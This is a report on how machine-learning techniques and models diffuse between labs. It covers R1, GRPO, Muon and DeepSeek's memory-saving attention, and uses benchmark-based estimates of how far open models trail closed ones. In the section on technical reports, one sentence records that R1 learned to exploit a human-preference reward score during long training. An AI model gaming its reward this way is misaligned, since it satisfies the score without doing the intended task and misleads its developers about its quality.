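# How fast machine-learning techniques spread between groups, and how long new models take to be understood

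## Three delays, and how other industries compare

In machine learning, diffusion means the spread of a technique or a model from the group that made it to others. A technique is a reusable way of building, training or running a model, such as a change to the model's internal design or a method for teaching it to reason step by step. Research groups often adopt one another's techniques within weeks. Building a model as good as the leader's usually takes months, and so does working out what a new model can and cannot do. These three delays start and end at different points, and one can be very short while the others stay long, but discussions of how fast AI spreads tend to treat them as one.

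The release of R1 by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025 shows the difference. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI had offered a reasoning model, o1-preview, since September 2024, but had not published its training method. DeepSeek described its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) and put the trained model online for anyone to download.

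The core of the method is simple. Researchers give a model that already handles text mathematics or programming problems whose answers a short program can check. They let it try each problem many times, then adjust it so that the kind of attempt that passed becomes more likely. This is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. Other groups were working with it before the end of January 2025. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) cites two projects already online that month, one from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, with results, and Open-R1, Hugging Face's public effort to rebuild DeepSeek's whole training process. The time to learn the technique, counted from DeepSeek's paper to another group's code, was therefore a few weeks at most. Some of that speed may be lucky timing, since several groups often pursue the same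 idea at once.

Learning the recipe did not give these groups a model equal to R1. The Hong Kong researchers used 8,000 training examples and a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), while R1 has 671 billion. When a small model picks up the same habit of reasoning, that strongly suggests the recipe works but does little to show that the model's developer has caught up. By April, *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) described Open-R1's test results as competitive with R1's, but a few good test scores don't establish general parity.

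Catch-up time is the time between a leading model reaching a level of capability and a follower reaching it. R1 was itself a follower, released four months after o1-preview. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis of scores on a set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, counts R1 as the first really capable open reasoning model, though still short of a full catch-up. People who only wanted to use R1 could download it and run it on enough hardware (DeepSeek's example instructions assume 16 high-end processors), but downloading a model does little to help them build the next one.

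The lag in understanding is the time between a model's release and a reliable public account of its capabilities and failures. For R1, this lag has no clear end date. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of the attempts to reproduce the model, notes that "many critical details remain undisclosed" and treats the best design of the learning algorithm and its rewards as an open question. Those gaps concern how DeepSeek made R1, and filling them would not have established what the model could do. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, lists an updated R1 dated 28 May 2025, about four months after the original. Tests of the January version that took longer than that described a model DeepSeek had already replaced.

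### How a language model is made

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict what comes next in a piece of text. The parameters start out more or less random. During pre-training, the first stage of training, the model predicts the next fragment of a text, a program compares the prediction with the real fragment, and an optimizer (the rule for adjusting parameters) changes the parameters slightly so that the prediction would have been better. The developer repeats this over an enormous body of text.

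All this takes compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Epoch AI estimates that the May 2025 version of R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Techniques can reduce the compute needed for a given result through better optimizers, better architectures (the layout of the calculation inside the model) and better choices of text. If a new optimizer reaches the same result with half the calculation, the developer has in practice doubled its compute. Researchers call this effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better techniques.

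A newly pre-trained model can continue text but is not yet much use as an assistant. Post-training, the training that comes next, shapes how it answers, reasons and acts. The developer may train it on examples of good answers, and may then apply reinforcement learning of the kind DeepSeek used. Developers can also use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Alongside R1, DeepSeek released six smaller distilled models based on Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters.

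Companies also apply techniques after a model has been trained. They give it written instructions, tools such as a search engine or a program that runs code, and an allowance of computing time for each answer. A larger allowance lets the model write more intermediate steps, which helps a great deal on hard problems in mathematics, software and science. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came mostly from making models bigger. That shift probably helps techniques spread, because a university group can try a post-training recipe on a small model in days, as the R1 reproductions showed, but cannot rerun a leading laboratory's pre-training.

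A language model's developers choose a training goal, such as predicting text or passing a check, but never write down what the model will be able to do. Its abilities arise as by-products of training, spread over billions of numbers that nobody can simply read. People have to discover them by trying the model out, and what they find depends on how they try. A spreadsheet's manual, by contrast, can be written before the product exists, because its programmers specify each function.

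In this report, a capability is therefore something a model can do under some workable set of instructions, tools and computing time, whether or not anyone has yet seen it do so. Elicitation means finding the prompts, tools, further training or computing time that bring a capability out. Researchers usually measure capabilities with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that their results no longer distinguish them. Even a new benchmark can mislead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the finding that results on tests before release do not reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk in the real world. Systems that answer expert-level science questions may fail to count the objects in a picture.

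### The groups involved

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, come mostly from closed laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its maker's service. Open-weight developers, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, let anyone download a model's trained parameters, or "weights". These terms describe models better than companies, because some companies make both kinds. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and Alibaba, known for its open Qwen models, made the large Qwen3-Max available only through its own service. A model with open weights may still have an unpublished training recipe, as people trying to rebuild DeepSeek's R1 found.

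Universities have far less compute than either kind of company, but they publish their work and can test a technique cheaply. TinyZero, from the University of California, Berkeley, was a deliberately low-cost attempt to reproduce R1's reasoning behaviour with a light training setup. Hobbyists modify open-weight models, run them on their own machines and share techniques online.

The following sections use two scales from outside evaluators, which measure models that others have made. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), made by Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score per model. The May 2025 version of R1 scores 142, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from April 2026, scores 158. The nonprofit evaluator METR uses the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. With such scales, evaluators can express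 a lead in months. Epoch AI put the average gap between the best open-weight and closed models at four months in May 2026, and its *Open-weight models* collection gives a gap of six to seven months for cybersecurity in October 2026.

### The yardstick from older industries

Whether a few weeks or a few months is fast depends on the comparison. The best-known figures on how quickly know-how spreads between firms come from the economist Edwin Mansfield's 1985 survey of 100 American firms. Rivals generally knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. They knew in detail how the product or process worked within about a year of its development.

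These are managers' estimates of when their competitors found something out, which managers seldom see happen. Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen (2021), in *Information Leakage, Imitation, and the Patent System*, used a 2014 survey of firms in Flanders that included similar questions. In trial interviews, the firms could easily say whether a leak or an imitation had happened, but found it hard to say even roughly how long it had taken. Only about 100 of the 423 firms in the main sample gave any estimate of the time. Their answers averaged 15 months for a leak and 19 months from a product's launch to its imitation. The two economists thought these answers were too few for their statistical models.

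The 15 months fall within Mansfield's range, but the evidence is too weak to conclude that three decades of computers and internet did not speed up leaks. The Flemish firms were small, with 46 employees on average, while Mansfield had surveyed firms that spent heavily on research.

The Flemish survey is more useful on the difference between learning what a rival is doing and matching it. About 65% of the firms said that important research decisions had leaked to competitors, but only 46% said that anyone had imitated their products or processes. A leak raised the probability of imitation by about 17 percentage points. Leaks therefore help copiers, but leave them much of the work.

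Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* reviews an earlier study of how long it took, and how much it cost, to copy 48 new products in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. On average, copying a product took about 70% of the time the innovator had needed and about 65% of the cost. For roughly one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, often because the innovator had built up practical experience that no patent disclosed. These copying times are measured from the start of the imitator's own research, so they are not catch-up times. Within four years of launch, rivals had imitated 60% of the successful patented products. Spread through a whole industry was slower. In coal, steel, railroads and brewing, it generally took more than ten years for every major American firm to begin using an important new technique. Mansfield's work on American industry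 thus gives a delay of about one year, four years or more than ten, depending on which event marks its end.

Patent citations can be used to track the spread of knowledge without relying on managers' memories. Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen note that economists commonly use them as a proxy for knowledge flows. If one firm's patent cites another's, the knowledge has presumably passed between them. Before a citation appears, however, somebody has to read the earlier work, build on it, write up the result and get it past a patent office, so much of any lag measured this way is follow-on research and paperwork. A firm that copies a method without publishing leaves no citation. A citation lag therefore covers the time until published use, whereas a survey like Mansfield's measures only how long firms take to hear of the work.

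Mansfield's figures do not carry over directly to machine learning. DeepSeek wanted outsiders to have its method and published it, whereas Mansfield asked about information that firms had reasons to guard. A training recipe is also largely software, which a rival can try on rented processors without building a plant. Catch-up times for models come from benchmark scores, and the older studies had no equivalent measure. It still seems safe to say that machine-learning groups take up a published technique much faster than manufacturers learned their rivals' secrets. We cannot tell from these studies how much of the difference comes from openness and how much from the nature of software.

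They also leave out the lag in understanding. A mine owner who bought a continuous mining machine knew what it was for. Drugs are a closer parallel to language models, because chemists cannot predict all of a compound's effects from its formula. But regulators require trials before a drug is sold.

Mansfield wrote of information "leaking out", which suggests that the firms lost it against their will. In *Cooperation Between Rivals*, von Hippel (1988) doubted this. He had found that engineers at competing steel firms deliberately gave each other practical know-how, expecting some in return, and he asked whether Mansfield's rapid transfers might be trading on a massive scale. A survey of dates cannot show whether information was leaked or traded. The difference is large for the firm, because only a trade brings it useful knowledge in return for the advantage it loses.

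## How a technique passes from one group to another

Much of the know-how that spreads between machine-learning groups is published by its owners, rather than leaked or traded. The form in which they publish it affects how much work a rival still has to do. The channels below are ordered roughly from those that carry the most know-how to those that carry the least, based on judgement rather than measurement.

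### What each channel carries

Researchers post preprints online without waiting for peer review. A preprint usually gives the idea, the equations and some test results. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) described GRPO, the learning algorithm DeepSeek used a year later for R1. The paper gave the formula and reported that GRPO had raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. Another group that wanted to use GRPO still had to write the program, collect suitable problems and find out whether the gain would hold in a larger model.

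Released code saves readers from programming a technique themselves and settles details that equations leave open. PyTorch, a software library that many groups use for training, now includes an optimizer called Muon. One setting follows the version by Muon's main developer, Keller Jordan, and another follows the version by the Chinese company Moonshot. Muon can be tried with a few lines of code, but making it work well in a different model can take longer. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) found that one type of layer in a hybrid model trained better with the older optimizer AdamW.

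A group that receives released weights gets a working model. Its developers can run the model, study its architecture, train it further or use its answers for distillation. Hsiao (2026) reported in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers were building products on Chinese open models. The weights don't reveal the training text or the order of the training stages, so anyone who wants to build a successor has to work those out.

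Companies often publish a technical report with a major model. Preprints tend to test one idea on a small scale, whereas a technical report shows which ideas worked together at full scale, and sometimes which didn't. The *DeepSeek-R1* report gives the learning rate, the number of answers per question and the length of training. Technical reports can also help rivals avoid failed runs. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that the model began to exploit its reward when DeepSeek trained it for too long on a score meant to imitate human preferences, so DeepSeek used that score only in the last 400 steps.

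Engineers also pass techniques to each other directly. Jordan (2024), in *Modded-NanoGPT*, says that a draft paper Jeremy Bernstein sent him prompted the experiments that made the Muon optimizer fast enough to be useful. Someone who gets a tip like this has an answer to a specific problem, often before it is published, but has to test it without much supporting evidence.

People who change jobs take with them knowledge they never wrote down, such as which experiments failed and how to rescue a training run that has gone wrong. Von Hippel observed that the results of joint research are best transferred by the employees who did the work, and that firms risk losing those results when employees leave. A new employer still has to supply the compute and rebuild the software tools. Transfers of this kind leave few dated records, so their speed is hard to establish.

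Rivals can learn where to look from the news that something works, even when that news includes nothing about the method. In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 study of how other groups matched OpenAI's GPT-3, Ben Cottier concluded that DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computing power to build such a model but had not realized how useful it would be. Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the factor that most sped up the followers, ahead of donated compute and free software.

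### Why engineers help their rivals

Publishing brings a researcher credit, but an engineer's reason for privately helping a competitor is less obvious. Von Hippel studied this kind of help at American steel minimills, which melt scrap in electric furnaces. He interviewed managers at the four largest firms and at six others he picked at random. All ten firms reported routinely trading process know-how, sometimes with direct competitors. He also interviewed managers at Quanex, which interviewees had pointed out as an exception, and they did not report routine trading.

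In the reports von Hippel collected, an engineer with a problem would call someone he had met at a conference. The other engineer helped if the information was useful but not vital to his own firm, and if the caller seemed able to return the favour one day. Some firms even trained a competitor's workers for free. Von Hippel could not check these separate reports, but they were detailed and very similar.

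He explains the behaviour with a simple calculation. Suppose two firms each know one trick that the other lacks. A trick earns a firm R if both firms have it, and R + ΔR if only that firm has it. If both keep their tricks secret, each earns R + ΔR. If they swap, each has two tricks and earns 2R. Swapping is therefore more profitable when R is larger than ΔR. With R = 10 and ΔR = 3, each firm earns 20 by swapping and 13 by keeping its trick secret. With ΔR = 15, secrecy earns 25 and swapping earns 20. A firm would earn most by taking the rival's trick and giving nothing back, but the rival would probably refuse to share with it again.

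For most know-how ΔR is small, because a competent firm could work out the same thing with some time and money. But ΔR can rise suddenly when time is short. Aerospace engineers told von Hippel and his students that they normally exchanged know-how freely, stopped when their firms were about to compete for an important government contract, and started again after the contract was awarded.

The calculation probably applies to much of machine learning, though this is an extrapolation from steel. A setting that keeps a training run stable might save a rival a few weeks, and the engineer who shares it can hope for similar help in return. A method that gives a company a clear market lead has a much larger ΔR, so laboratories have more reason to guard it.

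### From o1 to R1 and its variants

Rivals learned from OpenAI's announcement of o1-preview on 12 September 2024 that training a model to reason at length worked, but not how to do it. DeepSeek released R1 130 days later, on 20 January 2025. The dates alone don't show how much the o1 announcement influenced R1, since DeepSeek may already have been working on something similar. It had the main parts: its own large base model, DeepSeek-V3, and the reinforcement-learning algorithm GRPO.

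Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) simplifies an older algorithm, PPO, which trains an additional network to predict how well an answer will turn out and then rewards the model for doing better than predicted. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains that this network is hard to train for language models because the reward usually arrives only at the last word. GRPO drops the network and compares several answers to the same question with each other. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a developer then needs to hold two copies of the model in memory instead of three.

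One round works like this:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one question. DeepSeek used 16, but four are enough for an example.
2. A program checks the answers and gives 1 for a correct one and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward (0.25) from each reward and divides by the standard deviation (0.43). The correct answer gets an "advantage" of +1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58.
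4. The algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. It multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the answer's new probability to its old one. If the correct answer becomes 10% more likely, it contributes 1.1 × 1.73, or about 1.9. A cap on the ratio, for instance at 1.2, removes any benefit from going further, so one batch of questions cannot change the model too much.
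5. A small penalty discourages the model from drifting far from a reference copy of itself.

If three of the four answers had been correct, each correct one would have earned only +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73, so a correct answer counts for more when it is rare. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the comparison. Anyone who copies the formula therefore also needs problems of the right difficulty for their own model.

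DeepSeek first applied this procedure alone, in an experimental model called R1-Zero. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, and training ran for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers in total. The model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes the longer process needed for the finished R1. DeepSeek first trained the model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then ran reinforcement learning. Next, it had the model write many candidate answers, kept the best, and trained on about 800,000 samples that also covered ordinary writing. A second round of reinforcement learning then rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness as well as correctness.

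The small open projects of January 2025, such as the one in Hong Kong, mostly reproduced the R1-Zero part. Other groups soon applied GRPO to new kinds of problem. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey from March 2025, already lists SWE-RL, a model for repairing software. Its reward came from comparing its proposed fix with the one programmers had made, and it solved 41.0% of the tasks on a standard test. By January 2026, *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026), a paper on teaching language models to play Go, called GRPO "widely used". In May, *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) adapted it to models that use tools for mathematics and left out the penalty for drifting. By then groups were changing the algorithm to suit their own problems, so what later papers call "GRPO" often differs slightly from the version DeepSeek published.

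### Muon, from a speed contest to large models

Muon came out of a public contest. Jordan challenged people to train a small language model, in the class of OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2, to a fixed level of accuracy in the shortest time on eight Nvidia H100 processors. The starting time, in May 2024, was 45 minutes. Contestants published their code with each record, so the next person could build on it. On 4 October 2024, Muon cut the record from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. By January 2025, contestants had brought it below three minutes with many other changes, and *Aster* (2026) reports a record of 95.2 seconds.

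Most of a model's parameters sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. During training, AdamW, the usual optimizer for large models, scales the change to each number separately, while Muon treats the change to a whole matrix as one object. This change is a combination of separate directions, each with its own strength, and a few tend to be far stronger than the rest. Muon keeps the directions but makes their strengths nearly equal, so that the model also learns from the weak ones.

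A matrix M can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V hold the directions and Σ holds the strengths. Muon replaces M with approximately UVᵀ. Calculating UVᵀ exactly would be too slow, so Jordan's program approximates it. It first scales the matrix down so that no strength exceeds 1, then applies the formula 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵ five times, using only matrix multiplications, which the processors do quickly. For an update with two directions, one ten times as strong as the other, the strengths begin at about 0.995 and 0.0995 and are about 0.70 and 0.71 after five rounds.

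A contest record for a tiny model is weak evidence about large ones, and Jordan conceded that some of the contest's tricks were unlikely to scale. But he showed that the October 2024 recipe could train a 1.5-billion-parameter model to GPT-2's level for $233, compared with $576 for an earlier public recipe. The lower cost reflects the whole recipe, of which Muon was only a part.

Liu, Su and colleagues at Moonshot (2025) then found, in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, that Muon's advantage shrank as they trained larger models on more text. Some parameters grew beyond the range in which the computer's number format is precise. The researchers added weight decay, a standard method that pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step. They also found that the size of Muon's changes to a matrix depended on the matrix's shape. After they corrected for this, Muon could reuse settings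 that developers had already tuned for AdamW.

The third problem was the hardware. Developers split a large model across many processors, and AdamW can update each piece separately, but Muon needs the whole matrix. Moonshot wrote software to gather the pieces, calculate the update and discard what each processor did not need. In its tests, Muon matched AdamW's results with about 52% of the compute. Moonshot then trained Moonlight, a model with 16 billion parameters, on 5.7 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). On its *Moonlight-A3B* page, Moonshot AI calls this the first time Muon was scaled up and dates the paper to 24 February 2025, 143 days after the contest record. Moonshot released its code, and in July it used Muon for Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters.

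Some difficulties with Muon remained after Moonlight. *Dion* (2025) estimated in April 2025 how much extra computation Muon would need for a model the size of Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3. In theory the increase should have been about 0.5%, but the existing software made many processors repeat the same work. More than a year later, *Motif 3* (2026) reports that the model's developer, which used Muon as its main optimizer, still had to solve problems of this kind. The developer divided the work in its own way, moved some of the optimizer's data out of the processors' memory between steps, and borrowed QK-Clip, a method from Moonshot that stops certain internal values from growing too large under Muon.

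By September 2026, *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026) had described the Muon optimizer as "increasingly used" for pre-training. According to the paper, there was no known earlier study of whether a well-known pattern in how training becomes unstable, established for simpler optimizers, also holds for language models trained with Muon. Developers had adopted Muon because it worked, well before researchers could explain how it behaved.

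### DeepSeek's ways of saving memory

As a language model writes, it uses a calculation called attention to draw on the earlier text. It stores two sets of numbers, keys and values, for every earlier token in every layer so that it doesn't have to recompute them. This store, the KV cache, takes up fast, expensive memory and grows with the length of the text. *The AI Race Just Got Awkward* (insufferable.dev, 2026) gives its size as 389 GB per million tokens for DeepSeek's first model, nearly five times the 80 GB of memory on an H100 processor.

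DeepSeek-V2, from May 2024, introduced multi-head latent attention (MLA). It compresses each token's keys and values into one much shorter list of numbers, caches only that list, and expands it when needed. A Chinese commentary, 字母榜's *阿莫迪偷师姚顺雨，奥特曼偷师梁文锋* (2026), cites DeepSeek's own figure of a 93.3% smaller cache. In September 2025, the experimental version of DeepSeek-V3.2 added sparse attention, which mainly reduces computation. A small scoring component selects the earlier tokens that matter, and the model attends only to those. DeepSeek-V4, in 2026, combined this selection with further compression, and the commentary puts the cache of its larger version at 10% of V3.2's.

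According to insufferable.dev, the cache per million tokens fell from 389 GB in the first model to 48 GB in V3.2, 3.5 GB in V4-Flash and 0.89 GB in V4.1-Flash. The last two are the smaller models in their families, so better techniques don't account for all of the 437-fold drop.

Other Chinese developers' documents show that they adopted these methods. Moonshot built Moonlight on DeepSeek-V3's architecture, including MLA, and kept MLA in Kimi K2. Z.ai wrote in its February 2026 report on GLM-5 that it had adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention. Not every developer adopted them. *Motif 3* uses Moonshot's optimizer methods but describes a model with grouped-query attention, an older way to save memory in which several parts of the attention calculation share the same keys and values. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026) presents its own sparse method and cites DeepSeek's, so its developers knew of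 DeepSeek's work, but the citation doesn't show that they used it in a product.

The evidence for American companies is much weaker. insufferable.dev argues that Anthropic and OpenAI must have copied DeepSeek's cache methods, because in 2026 they cut the price of reading stored text by 60% and 80% between one model and the next. 字母榜 makes a similar claim about OpenAI, partly because the prices and maximum text lengths look alike. But prices also fall because of competition, better hardware or techniques that a company developed itself. Neither piece cites a statement from Anthropic or OpenAI that it uses these methods, so whether either company does is still a guess.

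### The delays in days

The table counts from the first public disclosure. "Another group" means someone other than the originator, and approximate figures rest on release dates.

| Technique | First disclosure | First documented use by another group | First use in a large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning through reinforcement learning, known only from o1-preview's results | 12 September 2024 | 130 days (R1) | 130 days (R1) |
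| R1's published recipe | 20 January 2025 | 11 days at most (small open reproductions) | 0 days (R1 itself) |
| Muon | 4 October 2024 | 37 days (first contest record without Jordan) | 143 days (Moonlight); about 280 days (Kimi K2) |
| MLA | May 2024 | about 290 days at most (Moonlight) | 0 days (DeepSeek-V2 itself) |
| DeepSeek's sparse attention | September 2025 | about 140 days at most (GLM-5) | 0 days (DeepSeek-V3.2 itself) |

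The delays were short for techniques that people could test on a small model with shared code. The contestants who kept Muon were working in the same public repository, so the 37 days measure reuse more than independent reproduction. MLA and sparse attention are part of a model's architecture, which a developer normally settles before pre-training. Even a company that likes the idea on the day it appears may therefore wait for its next large model. The delays of 140 and 290 days probably include much of this waiting, plus the training itself.

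### What slows copying

OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper in May 2020. Seven months later, DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, but did not release it. The first successful attempt to replicate GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, came 23 months after the paper. In a study for Rethink Priorities, Cottier found that compute was the largest obstacle, followed by a shortage of people with the skill to train models at that size. Ideas and data were lesser obstacles, since most of the ideas were public and the data cost far less than the computing.

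Cottier estimated that OpenAI had spent about $49 million on compute for GPT-3, including trial runs, and Meta about $6 million for its copy. Much of the saving came from newer processors. Free software and published advice also made the job easier. Money could make up for some lack of skill. A group with about $10 million for compute needed perhaps four people with two years of relevant experience between them, while a group with $2 million needed talent and hardware that only the top three to seven laboratories had. These are rough estimates with wide ranges.

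R1 followed o1-preview in a little over four months. Gopher is a fairer comparison for R1 than OPT-175B is, because DeepMind, like DeepSeek, already had a strong team and its own large computers. By that comparison, the delay for a well-equipped follower fell from seven months to about four, a much smaller drop than one from 23 months. The larger change is that DeepSeek let everyone download R1.

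In November 2022 Cottier was 90% confident that nobody could simply download a model clearly better than GPT-3. Capable open-weight models have since lowered the compute barrier for small groups by giving them a starting point for post-training experiments. But a new architecture or optimizer still reaches the largest models only through the few companies that can afford to pre-train them.

Engineering skill has become easier to obtain, too. Software libraries now contain methods that specialists once had to write themselves, and AI systems can do some of the work. Prime Intellect, a company that let AI agents compete in Jordan's speed contest in 2026, found that the agents were very good at tuning settings and combining known methods, but struggled to come up with new ideas and needed records set by humans to keep improving. Such agents are more useful to a group adopting a technique than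 to one inventing it, because adopting a technique is largely a matter of making someone else's method work in a new setting.

The hardest skills to replace are those that matter only at full scale. Muon's problems with growing parameters and repeated calculation hardly showed in a contest that lasted minutes. A company could find them only by running large, expensive experiments or by reading the report of someone who had. Secrecy therefore slows followers most when the leader has learned something from a large run and chooses not to publish it.

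## How far followers trail the leading models

Cost, scarce skills and secrecy all delay a follower, and benchmark scores can show the total delay. Most estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, but closed models trail each other too. In the table of scores behind Epoch AI's May 2026 study, Meta's closed model Muse Spark scores 155.1 on the ECI. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released 62 days earlier, scores slightly higher. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came out only 23 days after Google's Gemini 3 Pro and scores almost the same. That is very little time to build a leading model, so OpenAI was probably working on GPT-5.2 before it could see Google's model. A short gap between the releases of two models with similar scores therefore doesn't show that one company learned from the other.

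### One score from many benchmarks

To measure catch-up time, evaluators need a scale on which they can compare models from different years. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains that the ECI uses item response theory, a statistical method for test results. It gives each model a capability, c, and each benchmark a difficulty, d, and a slope, a. The predicted score is

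score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(c − d)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise above that point. On a benchmark with difficulty 140 and slope 0.1, a model with capability 150 should score 73%. With a slope of 0.3 it should score 95%, so the steeper benchmark better separates models with capabilities of 140 and 150. A program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best predict all the known results, so models don't all need to be tested on the same benchmarks.

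Epoch AI's scores can change as more results come in, and so can the lags calculated from them. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, scored 134.8 in the table for Epoch AI's October 2025 study and 140.6 in the May 2026 table. In the older table, the first closed model to score at least as high as Kimi K2 came out 303 days before it. In the newer table, the gap is 207 days, although the release dates are unchanged.

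### Epoch AI's daily comparison

Epoch AI's May 2026 study calculated how far open-weight models trailed the best model in the world on each day from 1 January to 28 May. For each day, it took the available open-weight model with the highest ECI score and found the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better than it. The gap is the time since that date, and the final estimate is the average gap over the whole period.

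Epoch AI used a bootstrap, a way of checking how much a result depends on the particular data available, to decide what counts as "significantly better". A program draws a new set of benchmark scores at random from the real set, returning each score to the pool after drawing it, so some scores appear more than once and others not at all. It then recalculates every model's capability from the new set and compares the open model with the older leader. The program repeats this many times, and Epoch AI treats the open model as having plausibly caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the repetitions.

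By this rule, open-weight models trailed by four months on average. The average gap in score was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11.

The 5% rule favours the follower, which can count as level even when it is probably still weaker. A model with few benchmark results can pass more easily because its score is more uncertain. When Epoch AI tried a stricter rule, which required the open model's central score to be higher than the closed model's, the average gap rose to six months.

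Epoch AI compares the 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The 5% rule also helps to explain why the gap in time is only four months. It shortens the gap in time but not the gap in points, which Epoch AI calculates directly from the central scores.

The October 2025 study covered January 2023 to October 2025 and found that open models trailed closed ones by an average of 3.5 months, which Epoch AI gives as three in its summary. It measured how long open models took to reach each level of capability, then averaged over levels instead of days. DeepSeek-V2, for example, counted as matching GPT-4 after about 14 months, scoring 125 to GPT-4's 126. At other times there was no gap, as in the summer of 2024, when Meta's open Llama 3.1 405B was on a par with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini. The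 90% confidence interval for the average ran from 1.1 to 5.3 months. Since four months is well within that range and the method had changed, the two studies are weak evidence that the gap grew.

### Kimi K2.6 as an example

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6 in Epoch AI's table. The earliest closed model there with at least that score is Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, with 153.5. The gap is 153 days, or about five months. GPT-5 Pro, from 7 October, and GPT-5, from August, fall just short, with 150.2 and 150.0. Some closed models have no score, including Grok 4 Heavy and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think from the summer of 2025. If either would have scored at least 151.6, the gap would be more than eight months.

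The 153-day gap is probably a slight underestimate, because Gemini 3 Pro scores higher than Kimi K2.6. Counting from GPT-5 Pro, which scores lower, gives 195 days. A straight line between the two closed models reaches Kimi K2.6's score of 151.6 on 25 October 2025, a gap of 177 days. Epoch AI's 5% rule could give a shorter gap, since Kimi K2.6 might also count as level with newer models such as GPT-5.2. That test compares both models within each random draw, so the published scores alone aren't enough to tell whether it does.

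The gap also depends on the day it is measured. On 19 April, the best open-weight models in the table scored below GPT-5, which was 255 days old. The next day, Kimi K2.6 cut the gap to 153 days. The gap then grew by a day every day, reaching 191 days by 28 May, because no open model with a higher score appeared. DeepSeek released V4-Pro on 24 April, but it had no ECI score yet. Estimates averaged over every day therefore tend to be longer than those made just after a new open model comes out.

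### Estimates from other tests

Other estimates for 2026 range from about three months to ten. One analysis covers 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private, with the private questions kept from developers. It measures the time between a closed model first passing a given score, such as 45% or 50%, and an open model doing so. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tests hacking skills. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, fitted trends to METR's time horizons, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The engineer Sebastian Raschka based his calculation on scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*.

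| What the test measures | Date or model | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| General capability, ECI (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months; 6 under the strict rule |
| Nine public benchmarks | 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
| Length of task, from METR's data (Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware) | Data to 1 September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Cybersecurity (AISI) | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
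| Cybersecurity (Epoch AI) | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Artificial Analysis scores (Raschka, in HeadTopics) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

All of these are well below the 23 months Meta took to replicate GPT-3, but they differ enough to need explaining.

### Public tests flatter open models

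The gap on private benchmarks is almost twice the gap on public ones. The most likely reason is that open-model developers tune their models more heavily to public tests, or fail to remove test questions from their training text. Epoch AI also suspects heavier tuning, and concludes that its own estimate of four months may be too low.

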